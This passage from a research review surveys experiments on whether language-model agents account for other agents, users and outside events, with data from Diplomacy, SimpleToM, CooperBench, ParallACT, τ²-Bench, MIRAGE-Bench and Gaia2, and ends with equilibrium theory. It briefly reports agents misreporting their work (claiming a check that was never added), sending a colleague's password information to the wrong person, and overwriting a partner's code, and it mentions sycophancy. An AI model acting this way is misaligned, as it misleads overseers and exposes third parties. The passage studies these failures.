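A replay is a harsh test because the agent cannot change its plan when the game departs from what it predicted. Small errors also build up when a model predicts each board from its own last prediction. After five phases, Qwen3-8B still scored 94.1 out of 100 for unit positions when given everyone's orders, but 55.4 when given only the agent's. Any imperfect model would therefore lower the success rate from 65.0%. With Qwen3-8B, it fell to 50.6% when the model was given the opponents' orders and to 42.2% when it had to predict them.

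This also limits the comparison with worlds that have a single actor. In Diplomacy, Qwen3-8B's replayed plans kept 65% of the success of playing directly, compared with more than 90% in ALFWorld and the two similar worlds. Even when the model knew everyone's orders, the plans kept only 78%, so Diplomacy is harder for other reasons too. Plans can also fail to carry over when there are no other actors. In a more open-ended setting, *From Word to World* found a consistency of 56%, which rose to nearly 100% when the imagined run began from real search results.

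The most important result is that Qwen3-8B overestimated the agent's success. It predicted success in 82.8% of games, but the same agent succeeded in 65.0% of real ones. Unpredictable opponents would explain errors, but not why the errors favour the agent so consistently. The optimizer's curse cannot explain this either, because DipNet chose the agent's orders without comparing the model's forecasts for different plans. The overestimate persisted when the researchers gave the agent a different version of DipNet. It was smaller in a similar test with a model trained on 320,000 examples, which judged 72.5% of its games successful, compared with 62.9% in the actual game.

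A likely explanation is that the imagined opponents attack too rarely, which lets the agent keep its supply centres. This could happen even if the model estimated the danger well. Suppose three neighbours each attack independently with probability 0.3. The most likely outcome is that none of them attacks, with probability 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, but the chance that at least one attacks is 66%. A forecaster that knew these probabilities but could write down only the most likely future would therefore predict a peaceful turn.

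In these experiments, the models wrote a single board at each step, always choosing the most probable next piece of text. This resembles the planner that kept only the most likely result of each action and so ignored flat tyres. The omission could therefore come from how the researchers turned the model's knowledge into a plan. Ni and colleagues recommend planning with a distribution over the others' actions instead.

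### Why more options did not help

Ni and colleagues also gave the agent up to 10 sets of orders to choose from in each movement phase. A language model predicted the board after each set, and the agent picked the one that seemed to leave it with the most supply centres, with a small bonus for surviving units.

When the model was given the opponents' orders, more options led to larger gains in the game. With 10 options, a Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples picked the best one almost as well as the rules engine did. When the same model was given only the agent's orders, more options raised the gains it predicted but barely raised the actual gains.

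Some of this is the optimizer's curse, which gets worse as the list of options grows. But a forecaster with useful information would still pick better orders from a longer list, even if it overestimated how good they were. The orders did not really improve, which suggests that the model could hardly distinguish good orders from bad ones without information about what the opponents would do.

Another experiment suggests why. The researchers changed the agent's orders and asked the model for a new prediction. Players write their orders in secret, so the change could not affect what the others did in that phase. When the change made no difference to the true board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a different board 59.6% of the time. The rate fell to 29.4% when the model had the other players' orders.

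Some of these false differences are reasonable, because a model that can't predict that an opponent will block a move can't predict that the move will fail. But if the model also predicts different moves by the opponents each time, it will wrongly attribute effects to the agent's orders. The same test is hard to interpret for the GPT-6 models. GPT-6-Sol gave consistent answers to repeated copies of the same question in only 3 of 17 cases.

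The objection that others are unpredictable is weaker in these experiments than in the human games. The opponents followed a fixed rule with no randomness, so a forecaster that had learned the rule would have predicted their orders exactly. But the language models had learned from human games, and DipNet only imitates people, so the models may have lacked the information needed to predict it. And because DipNet never learns from the agent's behaviour, the results do not show how the models would cope with opponents who adapt.

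An unrealistic imagined world can still be useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained one policy on 1,000 successful games from the actual engine and another on 1,000 successful games imagined by a language model. The policy trained on real games succeeded in 47.5% of test games, and the one trained on imagined games in 43.0%. Training on both sets raised the success rate to 53.5%, close to the 54.0% achieved by training on 2,000 real games.

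### Knowing what Mary knows

When a model fails to predict people in Diplomacy, it is hard to tell whether it doesn't understand them or doesn't use what it understands. The players' intentions are hidden, and the right answer depends on many moves at once. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses much easier cases, in which it is obvious what a person knows.

In one of their stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

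- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- If she paid, was that reasonable?

The first question tests explicit theory of mind, the ability to identify what someone believes. The other two test applied theory of mind, the ability to use that belief to predict or judge what the person does. Language models wrote 3,600 such stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

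| Model | Is she aware? (%) | What will she do? (%) | Was it reasonable? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Where models scored far below 50%, they were apparently judging Mary as if she knew about the mould. GPT-4o made the same kind of error with a story in which Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox and her neighbour sees her carrying it. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its explanation did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

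The models could do much better with help. When Gu and colleagues reminded GPT-4o of its own answer to the first question, its score rose from 49.5% to 82.8% for predicting behaviour and from 15.3% to 42.2% for judging it. A general instruction to think step by step raised the prediction score only to 62.8%. Combining the reminder with an instruction to think carefully about what each person was aware of raised the two scores to 93.5% and 94.7%. GPT-4o could therefore make the inference, but usually did not do so unprompted.

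### Does the gap persist?

Saxena and colleagues found a more extreme case in October 2026. GPT-oss-20B, a small open model from 2025, identified the mental state in every SimpleToM story and predicted behaviour correctly 69.6% of the time, but judged it correctly only 3.1% of the time. A reminder raised the score for judging behaviour to 17.6%. They also found that help with one question can lower a model's score on another. A solved example raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 66.0%, but lowered its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

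The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it. For Qwen2.5-7B, Gu and colleagues report 25.3% on behaviour and 23.4% on judgment, while Saxena and colleagues report 50.7% and 74.0%. Both used the same stories, but Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer's text instead of asking it to reply. A single score is therefore poor evidence of what a model would do in another setting.

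In some tests, models do poorly even when they have the right information. DynToM, another benchmark, tests models on how a character's beliefs, emotions and intentions change over five scenes. When Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct mental states in each scene, Llama-3.1-8B's overall accuracy rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 35.7% to 42.2%. Here the models seem to have had trouble with the reasoning itself, although presenting the table differently might have helped more.

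In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on real conversations involving counselling, emotional support and persuasion. Most models identified a speaker's mental state at least 80% of the time. The researchers then replaced the conversation with a description of what the speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt and knew, and how much they trusted the other person, and asked the models which of four continuations fitted it. Most scored close to or below the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%.

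Gemini's score is good evidence that the gap is not inherent to language models. The other models' low scores are harder to interpret. Removing the conversation prevents a model from simply picking the continuation that stays on topic, but a deployed model can normally see what people have said. Yadav and colleagues found that scores rose steadily as they restored the conversation. A human expert answered every question correctly, but on a sample of only 20. Most models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, while Gemini could reason first.

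### Omissions that are represented but unused

The models in these tests take Mary into account, but they predict her behaviour as if she had all the information they have, much as the self-play agents in *Overcooked* acted as if their partner were a copy of themselves. The models have usually represented the difference between her information and theirs, since they can describe it when asked, but their predictions leave it out.

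This is a poor fit for the simplification hypothesis, because Mary's ignorance of the mould is easy for GPT-4o to handle. The model identifies it almost every time and, with the right prompting, can use it almost every time too. A better explanation for the omission is that the text mentions the mould but not Mary's ignorance of it, so the model has to infer her ignorance without a cue from the question.

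In Diplomacy the other actors are hard to predict, and the resulting plans look better than they are, as we would expect from the hypothesis. But the overestimate depended on missing information. When Qwen3-8B was given the opponents' orders, it took them into account and predicted success in 55.6% of games, below the agent's true rate of 65.0%. An agent in a real game never has that information, so it would need a way to plan for several possible moves by its opponents.

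## Do language-model agents plan around other agents, users and outside events?

The agents that played Diplomacy had no way to find out their opponents' orders. Language-model agents that write software or do office work can often get information about others. A coding agent can ask another agent what it is changing or read what it has already written, and a support agent can ask a customer what their phone shows. This makes it easier to tell whether an agent lacks this information or has it and plans without it. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can run the finished code to see if it works.

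### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents that must each add a feature to the same software. For example, one agent might make images editable while the other adds a backup function, and both have to change the code that saves an image. Each agent works on its own copy, sees only its own assignment and can send messages to its partner. A program then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

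The benchmark has 652 of these tasks, from 12 open-source libraries. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each group of features, which shows that every task is possible. But in 77.3% of the tasks, their separate solutions for the two features conflict.

Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks when they worked in pairs, with each agent adding one feature. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. This doesn't prove that the paired agents neglected each other, because the single agent had both feature descriptions, while each paired agent had only one and had to learn about the other feature from messages.

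Larger groups did worse. On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if every extra agent adds another feature that can fail. The two-agent result is what we would expect if each agent succeeded independently about 83% of the time, and at that rate all four agents would succeed in 47% of cases. The actual 30.0% is well below that, so the agents probably also interfered with each other's work.

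The agents' messages reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not significantly raise any model's success rate, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. Khatua and colleagues describe a pair that agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what parameter values to use. Their changes merged without conflict, but the resulting program failed.

To find out why pairs fail, the researchers read 50 failed runs and grouped the causes into three categories.

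| Cause | What happened | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One agent clearly explained what it was doing, and the other acted as if that work did not exist | 42 |
| Commitment | An agent did not do what it had promised | 32 |
| Communication | An agent did not share what its partner needed, or did not answer a question | 26 |

In one expectation failure, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where it would put the code. The first agent then went ahead as if that code would not be there. In a commitment failure, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the merged code had no such check.

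The expectation failures are the closest thing in this study to an agent representing something and leaving it out of its plan. The researchers' software puts each message straight into the recipient's next prompt, so the recipient had the information. However, the 42% figure comes from only 21 of 50 runs, and the true share could easily be anywhere between 28% and 56%. The categories also depend on how the researchers interpreted each failure.

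Khatua and colleagues hypothesize another explanation. Developers train models to be wary of claims they cannot check, because users may try to mislead them. An agent that works on its own copy of the code cannot check what its partner says about the other copy, so it may have considered the partner's message and decided not to rely on it. Letting the agent see its partner's code would help to determine whether it distrusted the message or neglected it.

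### Telling an agent that it has company

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) varied what coding agents knew about each other. Its benchmark, ParallACT, is built from 155 pairs of requests that two programmers might independently give their own coding agents.

In 85 of the pairs, labelled "contradictory", both requests involve changing the same code. The label is slightly misleading, because one program can satisfy both requests. For example, one pair concerns a function in the automation tool Ansible that checks whether a name is valid. One request is for stricter rules, such as rejecting accented letters, and the other is for an option to accept names with dots, such as "foo.bar". A programmer who knew about both requests could easily write a function that satisfies them. But if one agent rewrites the function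 and the other adds the option to the old version, the two changes can't be merged mechanically.

The other 70 pairs are "complementary", meaning the two pieces of code have to fit together. They might not if one agent's function returns a list and the other's code expects a dictionary.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs, 50 of them contradictory. They also tested three open-weight models on all 155, running each model in two agent programs. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests, with the results for the open-weight models averaged.

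| Condition | Contradictory, Opus 4.8 (%) | Contradictory, open-weight (%) | Complementary, Opus 4.8 (%) | Complementary, open-weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 60 | 86 | 72 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16 | 19 | 57 | 53 |
| Two agents, told of each other | 26 | 19 | 60 | 58 |
| Free messaging | 20 | 24 | 63 | 66 |
| Messaging at set checkpoints | 22 | 27 | 71 | 64 |
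| Messaging, and each knows the other's request | 56 | 48 | 83 | 71 |
| One agent after the other | 54 | 60 | 77 | 71 |

The unaware agents had no way of knowing that other agents were present, so even an agent that was excellent at planning around others would have had the same problem. The fall from 62% to 16% is therefore not evidence that agents leave each other out of their plans.

A test can show that agents leave each other out of their plans only if the agents know about each other. When the researchers told each Opus agent that another was at work, the number of successful contradictory pairs rose from 8 to 13 out of 50, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). For the open-weight models, the average did not change. On the complementary pairs, the open-weight models improved by 5 points, but the gain was significant for only two of the six combinations of model and program.

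The agents learned very little about their colleague, so this result may not show that they ignored it. They were told in the extra instruction that another agent was working in the same repository on a related requirement, and that its changes would not be visible. They were not told what that requirement was, or that someone would merge the two versions and test the result against both requirements. An agent working on the Ansible function might keep its changes small, but it could not guess that the other request needed an option for dots. An agent that thought hard about its colleague might therefore score little better than one that forgot about it.

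The condition in which each agent also sees the other's request is a better test. Opus agents succeeded in 56% of contradictory pairs in this condition, which is not significantly different from the 62% for a single agent (p = 0.51), so most of their failures in the other parallel conditions seem to come from missing information. Knowing the other request was not enough for the open-weight models, which reached 48%, compared with 60% for a single agent.

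This condition changes several things at once, though. The agents learn about both the other request and the merge, and they are instructed to solve the two requests together. In 15% of the contradictory conversations, one Opus agent did both jobs while the other withdrew, which is much the same as having a single agent.

### Good halves that do not fit

Mediratta and colleagues also distinguish competence failures, in which an agent's code fails the tests for its own request, from integration failures, in which both agents' code passes separately but no way of combining it passes. When Opus worked alone on both requests, 92% of its failures came from code that did not do what the tests required. When two agents worked in parallel on contradictory pairs, 58% of the failures were integration failures.

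In the unaware condition, the first agent's code passed its own tests in 68% of the pairs and the second agent's in 92%. At least one of them passed in 98%, so both passed in 68 + 92 − 98 = 62%, the same as the single agent's success rate. The two agents therefore wrote working code for both requests as often as one agent did, and the fall to 16% came from combining their code.

Better programming would not solve this problem. When the researchers let each agent run the tests for its request while it worked, each agent passed its own tests in 98% of the pairs, but the combined code satisfied both requests in only 38%. A single agent given both sets of tests satisfied both requests in 98%.

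A better way of merging the code might help more. The researchers tried three methods and counted a success if any worked. The most sophisticated was a language model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A stronger model that knew both requests would probably succeed in some cases where all three methods failed. The researchers chose pairs of requests that would cause conflicts, so the results show how agents handle conflicts, not how common conflicts are.

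### What agents do with messages

Opus agents that could send messages through a shared file did no better than those that were just told of each other. The best version gave each agent a private inbox and told it to compare plans at set checkpoints. It succeeded in 32% of the contradictory pairs, significantly more than the 16% for unaware agents (p = 0.04). But the study made many comparisons, so a result this close to the usual threshold is weak evidence. This version also cost more than twice as much as a single agent.

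According to Mediratta and colleagues, 88% of the agents' conversations about contradictory pairs discussed the code that both agents needed to change, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But timing was often a problem, because an agent had to run a command to read its messages, and most did so only near the start and end of their work. The agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

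An agent that starts editing without checking its inbox is planning as if its partner had nothing to tell it. This is a clearer case of omission than anything in the unaware condition, because the agent could have got the information with one command. The omission also has little to do with difficulty, since the command is trivial to run and the agents could understand the messages once they had read them.

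Unread messages can't be the whole explanation. In CooperBench, messages arrived automatically and pairs still failed. In ParallACT, 61% of the contradictory runs in which the agents reached a concrete agreement still ended in a merge conflict. Sometimes both agents wrote the agreed design into the same function, but with different variable names or quotation marks. Merging software compares text, so it registers a conflict even when the two versions would do the same thing. These agents had planned around each other but had not considered how their files would be merged.

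The agents did better when they knew each other's requests, largely because they decided who would edit the disputed code. They did this in 85% of the contradictory conversations. Pairs that chose an editor succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for pairs that didn't. The pairs that chose one may have had easier tasks, so the difference doesn't prove that the choice caused the success.

Agents can fail at a shared task for reasons other than leaving their partners out of their plans. In *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*, Silva and Macharet (2025) placed two agents in a simulated building with two victims. Each agent carried the supplies that one of the victims needed. The agents knew the map and what each victim needed, and they broadcast a message after every step. In eight of the 16 runs, they failed to save both victims. In several of these, an agent went to a victim it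 did not have the right supplies for. Other agents gave up too early or got stuck in loops. Many of these mistakes would have been just as bad if the agent had been alone. The models were small, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

### Taking turns, and misreading the history

Pairs of agents did much better when the second agent started from the code that the first had finished. Opus succeeded in 54% of the contradictory pairs, and the open-weight models reached 60%, the same as a single agent. This cost about as much as working in parallel. The second agent never sees the first agent's request, but it can see the resulting code and usually leaves it working. However, the second agent has to wait for the first, and Mediratta and colleagues point out that taking turns is impractical when a hundred agents share a codebase.

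In 23% of the hand-offs on contradictory pairs, the second agent removed at least half of the lines the first had just added. The first request's tests then passed in 37% of runs, compared with 73% when this did not happen.

When agents could see the edit history, which records who changed what, the share of hand-offs with overwriting rose from 15% to 30%. The researchers had expected the history to make agents more careful. In runs where the agents took two turns each, the share in which an agent restored lines that the other had removed also rose, from 15% to 39%.

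The agents' written reasoning suggests that they often mistook the other agent's changes for a failed attempt at their own task. They compared the changes with their own request, found a mismatch, and replaced them. Without the history, an agent sometimes took the same code for an established part of the program and built on it. The history also made it easy for agents to bring back their earlier version, and they used it in 31% of the cases where they restored their own lines.

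An agent that does this has noticed the other agent but mistaken its goal. The instructions in ParallACT make this mistake easy. They say that another agent has already worked in the repository and tell the new one to continue from there, without mentioning that the earlier agent had a different request. A person given the same instructions might well assume that both agents were working on the same job. Stating the earlier request in the instructions would show how much of the overwriting this misunderstanding causes.

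### Users who act only when asked

An agent may also have to plan around its user. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 114 technical-support tasks for a phone company. The agent can look up and change the company's records, but only the customer can operate the phone, for example to turn off airplane mode. Another language model plays the customer and uses a simulated phone.

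The researchers compared this with a version in which the agent controls everything itself, including the phone. GPT-4.1 solved about 52% of the tasks alone and 34% when it had to guide the customer. For o4-mini, the figures were about 67% and 42%. Both models are from early 2025, so these results do not show how well agents handle users in late 2026.

An agent that left the customer out of its plan might, for instance, assume that an instruction had worked as soon as it gave it. But even an agent that took full account of the customer would have had a harder job, because it had to explain each step in words, wait for the answer and interpret it. Agents did better with a simulated office administrator who was comfortable with phones than with a simulated retired librarian who found technology overwhelming. The simulated customers also made mistakes, and in three of 50 sampled conversations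 a customer's error was serious enough to prevent a solution.

The two conditions also differed in what the agent was told. An agent working alone received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as success, while an agent with a customer had to find these things out. In a third condition, the researchers gave the agent the exact steps it and the customer needed to take. This raised the success rates, particularly for o4-mini, so some of the failures with a customer came from not knowing the solution.

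The simulated customer also has little independence. Barres and colleagues designed it to use the phone in response to the agent's requests, because this makes the tests more reliable. Real customers may restart their phones mid-call or change a setting without mentioning it. The benchmark measures how well an agent can act through somebody else, but not whether it would allow for what that person does unprompted.

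### Missing what is on the screen

Agents can also overlook visible signs that events have departed from their plans. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to send two colleagues, Mike and Mark, separate messages about their passwords. After writing to Mike, the agent clicked on Mark's name, but the click did not work and the screen still showed the conversation with Mike. The agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's password information to Mike.

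The researchers call it an unexpected environmental transition when an action does not have the result the agent anticipated. Someone else might have interfered, the software might have failed, or the agent might have issued the wrong command. They collected snapshots of such moments and asked different models what they would do next. Another language model judged the answers. The models acted as if the expected change had happened in 21% to 56% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best and two Llama models did worst.

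These percentages are rough because the judge agreed with human raters only about three-quarters of the time across the whole benchmark. The researchers also picked moments when agents were likely to go wrong, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Even so, the cases are useful because missing information cannot explain them. The researchers kept only moments at which the agent's input contained enough evidence for the right decision. The evidence was also easy to interpret, since the agent only had to read whose conversation was open. Instead, it planned as if it had got the result it expected. Agents that ignored only what was hard to predict or control would not make this mistake.

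In some tests, a colleague replied to the agent's message with a question. Some weaker models failed to notice the reply, even though it was on the screen, and either declared the task finished or kept waiting for an answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents invent facts about their surroundings partly because training for conversation encourages them to fill gaps with something plausible.

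### When the world does not wait

In most tests of language-model agents, nothing changes while the agent is thinking. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated smartphone on which the clock keeps running. Friends reply to messages, appointments pass, and the time a model takes to respond counts as time on the phone.

Two groups of tasks are particularly relevant. "Adaptability" tasks require the agent to respond to a change, for example by updating the calendar if a friend suggests a different time for viewing a property. "Time" tasks have deadlines. In one, the agent has to ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The table compares these with "execution" tasks, which require a long series of actions but no response to outside events.

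| Model | Execution (%) | Adaptability (%) | Time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, low | 52.7 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 31.9 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 |

GPT-5 may have scored zero on the time tasks because it was too slow, rather than because it was failing to plan for events that happen while it works. The more it reasoned, the better it did on the execution tasks and the worse it did on the time tasks. Froger and colleagues tested this explanation by stopping the clock while the model generated its response. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5's score on the time tasks rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

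In about a third of the tasks, GPT-5 could work out what to do but did it too late. A perfect model of everyone's behaviour would not have helped in those tasks. The experimenters fixed the level of reasoning effort, so the model could not switch to a faster mode when a deadline was close.

The remaining failures may involve omissions, but they could also have other causes. Some tasks require several actions within a short period, and the software that ran the agents allowed only one at a time. Other tasks may simply have been difficult. The lower scores on the adaptability tasks are also hard to interpret. In the property example, the user tells the agent in advance that the friend may suggest a change, so the agent has to remember the instruction, notice the reply and act on it, but doesn't have to anticipate the change. All these models are from 2025, so the scores are best read as a record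 of how agents failed then.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, looked more closely at the difference between acting wrongly and acting too late. One of their test environments is Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road without being hit by a car. They measured time in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Suppose the cars move one square for every 100 tokens the model writes, and the model writes 400 tokens of reasoning before each move. A car three squares away will hit the frog before the model decides what to do.

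They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways. One version learned in a game that waited for it to move. A second learned to choose a move within a fixed number of tokens, so it always answered in time. The third learned in a game that kept running, slowly at first and then faster, and received each new position while it was still reasoning. The table shows how each version's games ended on a task that none of them had trained on.

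| How the model learned | Tokens between moves of the cars | Won (%) | Made a wrong move (%) | Acted too late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game waited | 400 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 50.8 |
| The game waited | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 400 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 50 | 24.2 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| The game kept moving | 400 | 94.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| The game kept moving | 50 | 69.3 | 11.7 | 19.0 |

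The first version lost because it reasoned as if the cars would stand still until it had finished, never because it made a wrong move. The cars are very easy to predict, since they slide along their rows and reappear on the other side. The model left out their movement because its training had never given it a reason to include it. This supports the explanation that agents omit what was missing from their training environment, and counts against the idea that they omit whatever is hard to handle.

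Part of the remedy was to give the model up-to-date information. Agent software normally shows a model nothing new until it has acted, so a slow model may choose a move for a position that no longer exists. Gaia2's software also delivers notifications only between steps. In a second game, Snake, with 200 tokens between updates, training in a game that kept moving while the model reasoned raised the average reward from 0.16 to 0.56 out of 1. Adding each new position to the model's reasoning as it appeared raised it further, to 0.94. On a version of Snake the model had not trained on, adding the positions helped less, raising the reward from 0.57 to 0.67.

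With 50 tokens between updates, the new positions made little difference, and speeding the game up gradually during training helped more. Schneider and colleagues note that the gradual approach only works where the trainer can control how fast the world changes. They could slow down the cars in Frogger until the model learned to cope, but a trainer can't slow down real traffic.

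## Why does an omission survive experience?

A learning agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and it can interpret them only with the models it has. Either limit can preserve an omission indefinitely, even if the agent reasons perfectly.

### A loss that never appears in the data

Suppose people block corridor A for the same 12 hours every day. A trip through A takes 30 seconds in a busy hour and 10 in a quiet one, while corridor B always takes 16. A robot that models people uses A in quiet hours and B in busy ones, and averages 13 seconds.

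A second robot has no people in its model and stores a single travel time for each corridor. If it relied on its floor plan, it would always use A and average 20 seconds, 7 more than the first robot. So its engineers have it try both corridors at all hours for a week. It learns that A takes 20 seconds and B takes 16, and always uses B from then on.

Experience has cut the robot's loss from 7 seconds to 3, but will not reduce it further. Every trip now takes 16 seconds, as the robot predicts, so its prediction error is zero. Its decision error is 3 seconds, but the robot cannot detect this from its new data.

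More trips through A would not help if they were spread evenly over the day. They would take 4 seconds longer than B on average, and the robot's estimate for A would stay at 20 seconds. The times from the first week did contain a clue, because they were always 10 or 30 seconds and the slow trips always fell in the same hours. But a robot that stores one number per corridor can only treat that pattern as noise.

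### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

A third robot can store a separate time for each hour, but by chance it has tried A only in busy hours, and it assumes that A is just as slow in quiet ones. It also uses B all day and loses 3 seconds a trip. A single trip through A in a quiet hour would correct this assumption, but the robot expects such a trip to waste 14 seconds, so it never makes one.

The third robot is in a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Fudenberg and Levine developed for games in the early 1990s. Everyone acts optimally given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. Let s be what a player sees before acting, x the action, y the result and σ(x | s) the probability that the player takes x after seeing s. The player believes that results have probabilities Q̂, while the true probabilities, given how everyone plays, are Q. Every player's strategy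 must be optimal given Q̂, and

Q̂(y | s, x) = Q(y | s, x) whenever σ(x | s) > 0.

Self-confirming equilibrium assumes that players observe their own actions and the results, but it puts no limit on what they believe about actions they never take. In the better-known Nash equilibrium, those beliefs must be correct too. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that a player in a self-confirming equilibrium may have an adequate model but lack the data to correct a false belief.

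### When the truth is not among the options

The second robot has a deeper problem, because none of the models it can consider is true. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium for such agents. It is named partly after the statistician Berk, who showed in 1966 that a learner whose models are all wrong will still settle on the one closest to the truth.

"Closest" has an exact meaning. Let Q(y | a) be the true probability of result y after action a, and Q_θ(y | a) the probability according to model θ. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

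K(θ, a) = E[ ln( Q(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a) ) ],

where E is the average over what really happens after a. It is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right. If the agent takes each action with frequency σ(a), the best-fitting models are those that minimise

Σ_a σ(a) K(θ, a).

The behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the agent can hold a belief that meets two conditions:

- Every action the agent takes is optimal given the belief.
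- The belief gives weight only to best-fitting models.

In a game, every player must meet both conditions, given how the others play.

If the second robot assumes that travel times vary around a fixed average with normally distributed noise of a fixed size, its best-fitting estimate is the one with the smallest average squared error. Trips through corridor A take either 10 or 30, equally often. An estimate of 10 or 30 gives an average squared error of (0² + 20²)/2 = 200, while an estimate of 20 gives 100, so the robot settles on 20.

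Once the robot uses only B, σ(A) is zero, so A drops out of the sum and the data no longer restrict what the robot believes about A. Exploration distinguishes the two equilibria here. It would correct the third robot, whose beliefs allow for the truth, but the second would arrive at the same 20.

A model can even be wrong about the actions an agent takes and still predict their results perfectly. Esponda and Pouzo's survey describes a worker whose output is (ability + effort) × return, and who is overconfident about ability. To illustrate, suppose that true ability and the true return are both 1, the worker is certain that ability is 2, and the worker's payoff is output minus e²/2, where e is effort. The worker blames disappointing output on a low return and puts in less effort. Effort and the believed return both settle at 0.62, although the best effort is 1. The worker then predicts an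 output of (2 + 0.62) × 0.62 ≈ 1.62, which matches the actual output of (1 + 0.62) × 1 = 1.62.

### What the theory assumes

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their agents update beliefs by Bayes' rule, believe that the environment is not changing, and choose what looks best for the current round. Small random changes in payoffs keep behaviour from jumping when beliefs barely change. The set of models must be closed and bounded, and predictions must vary smoothly from one model to the next. At least one model must also give some probability to everything that can happen. The theory therefore excludes a planner that gives a blocked corridor zero probability, but not one that allows for random delays. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends the framework to agents whose actions change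 the state they will face next.

An agent's behaviour may never settle. In one example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and would sell 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only slopes that are too shallow. After a long spell at 2, the best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68, so the monopolist raises the price. Sales are then lower than predicted, which makes 2 look better again. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36. Sales keep contradicting the model, but the monopolist responds only by switching to another line that is too shallow.

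This theory makes the strong assumption that its agents never suspect all their models might be wrong. But the second robot's engineers could discover the problem by plotting the first week's trips by time of day.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the theory to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. An agent with a correct model settles on honesty whenever honesty is more likely to succeed than flattery. An agent with the wrong model that the paper considers is certain to settle on honesty only if honesty succeeds more than half the time and flattery less than half. If honesty succeeded 80% of the time and flattery 60%, honesty would be the better policy, but this agent might not settle on it. The result concerns an idealised agent, so it cannot show that real models flatter people for this reason.

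### Do people neglect their competitors?

The best-known human parallel is an experiment on starting businesses. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) tested whether people enter markets too readily because they overrate themselves. In each round, every participant had $10 and chose whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight firms. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Ranks were random in 12 rounds, and in another 12 they depended on participants' scores on puzzles or a quiz, which they took only after making all their decisions.

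For some sessions, the researchers told people during recruitment that skill would affect their earnings, so those who signed up tended to be confident. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women, because most of the original sessions had included only men. The table shows the average total profit of all entrants in a round.

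| Experiment | How people were recruited | Random ranks ($) | Ranks based on skill ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo | Ordinary invitation | 19.79 | 10.83 |
| Camerer and Lovallo | Told that skill would matter | 13.96 | −13.13 |
| Danková and Servátka | Ordinary invitation | 25.21 | 23.75 |
| Danková and Servátka | Told that skill would matter | 33.33 | 28.54 |

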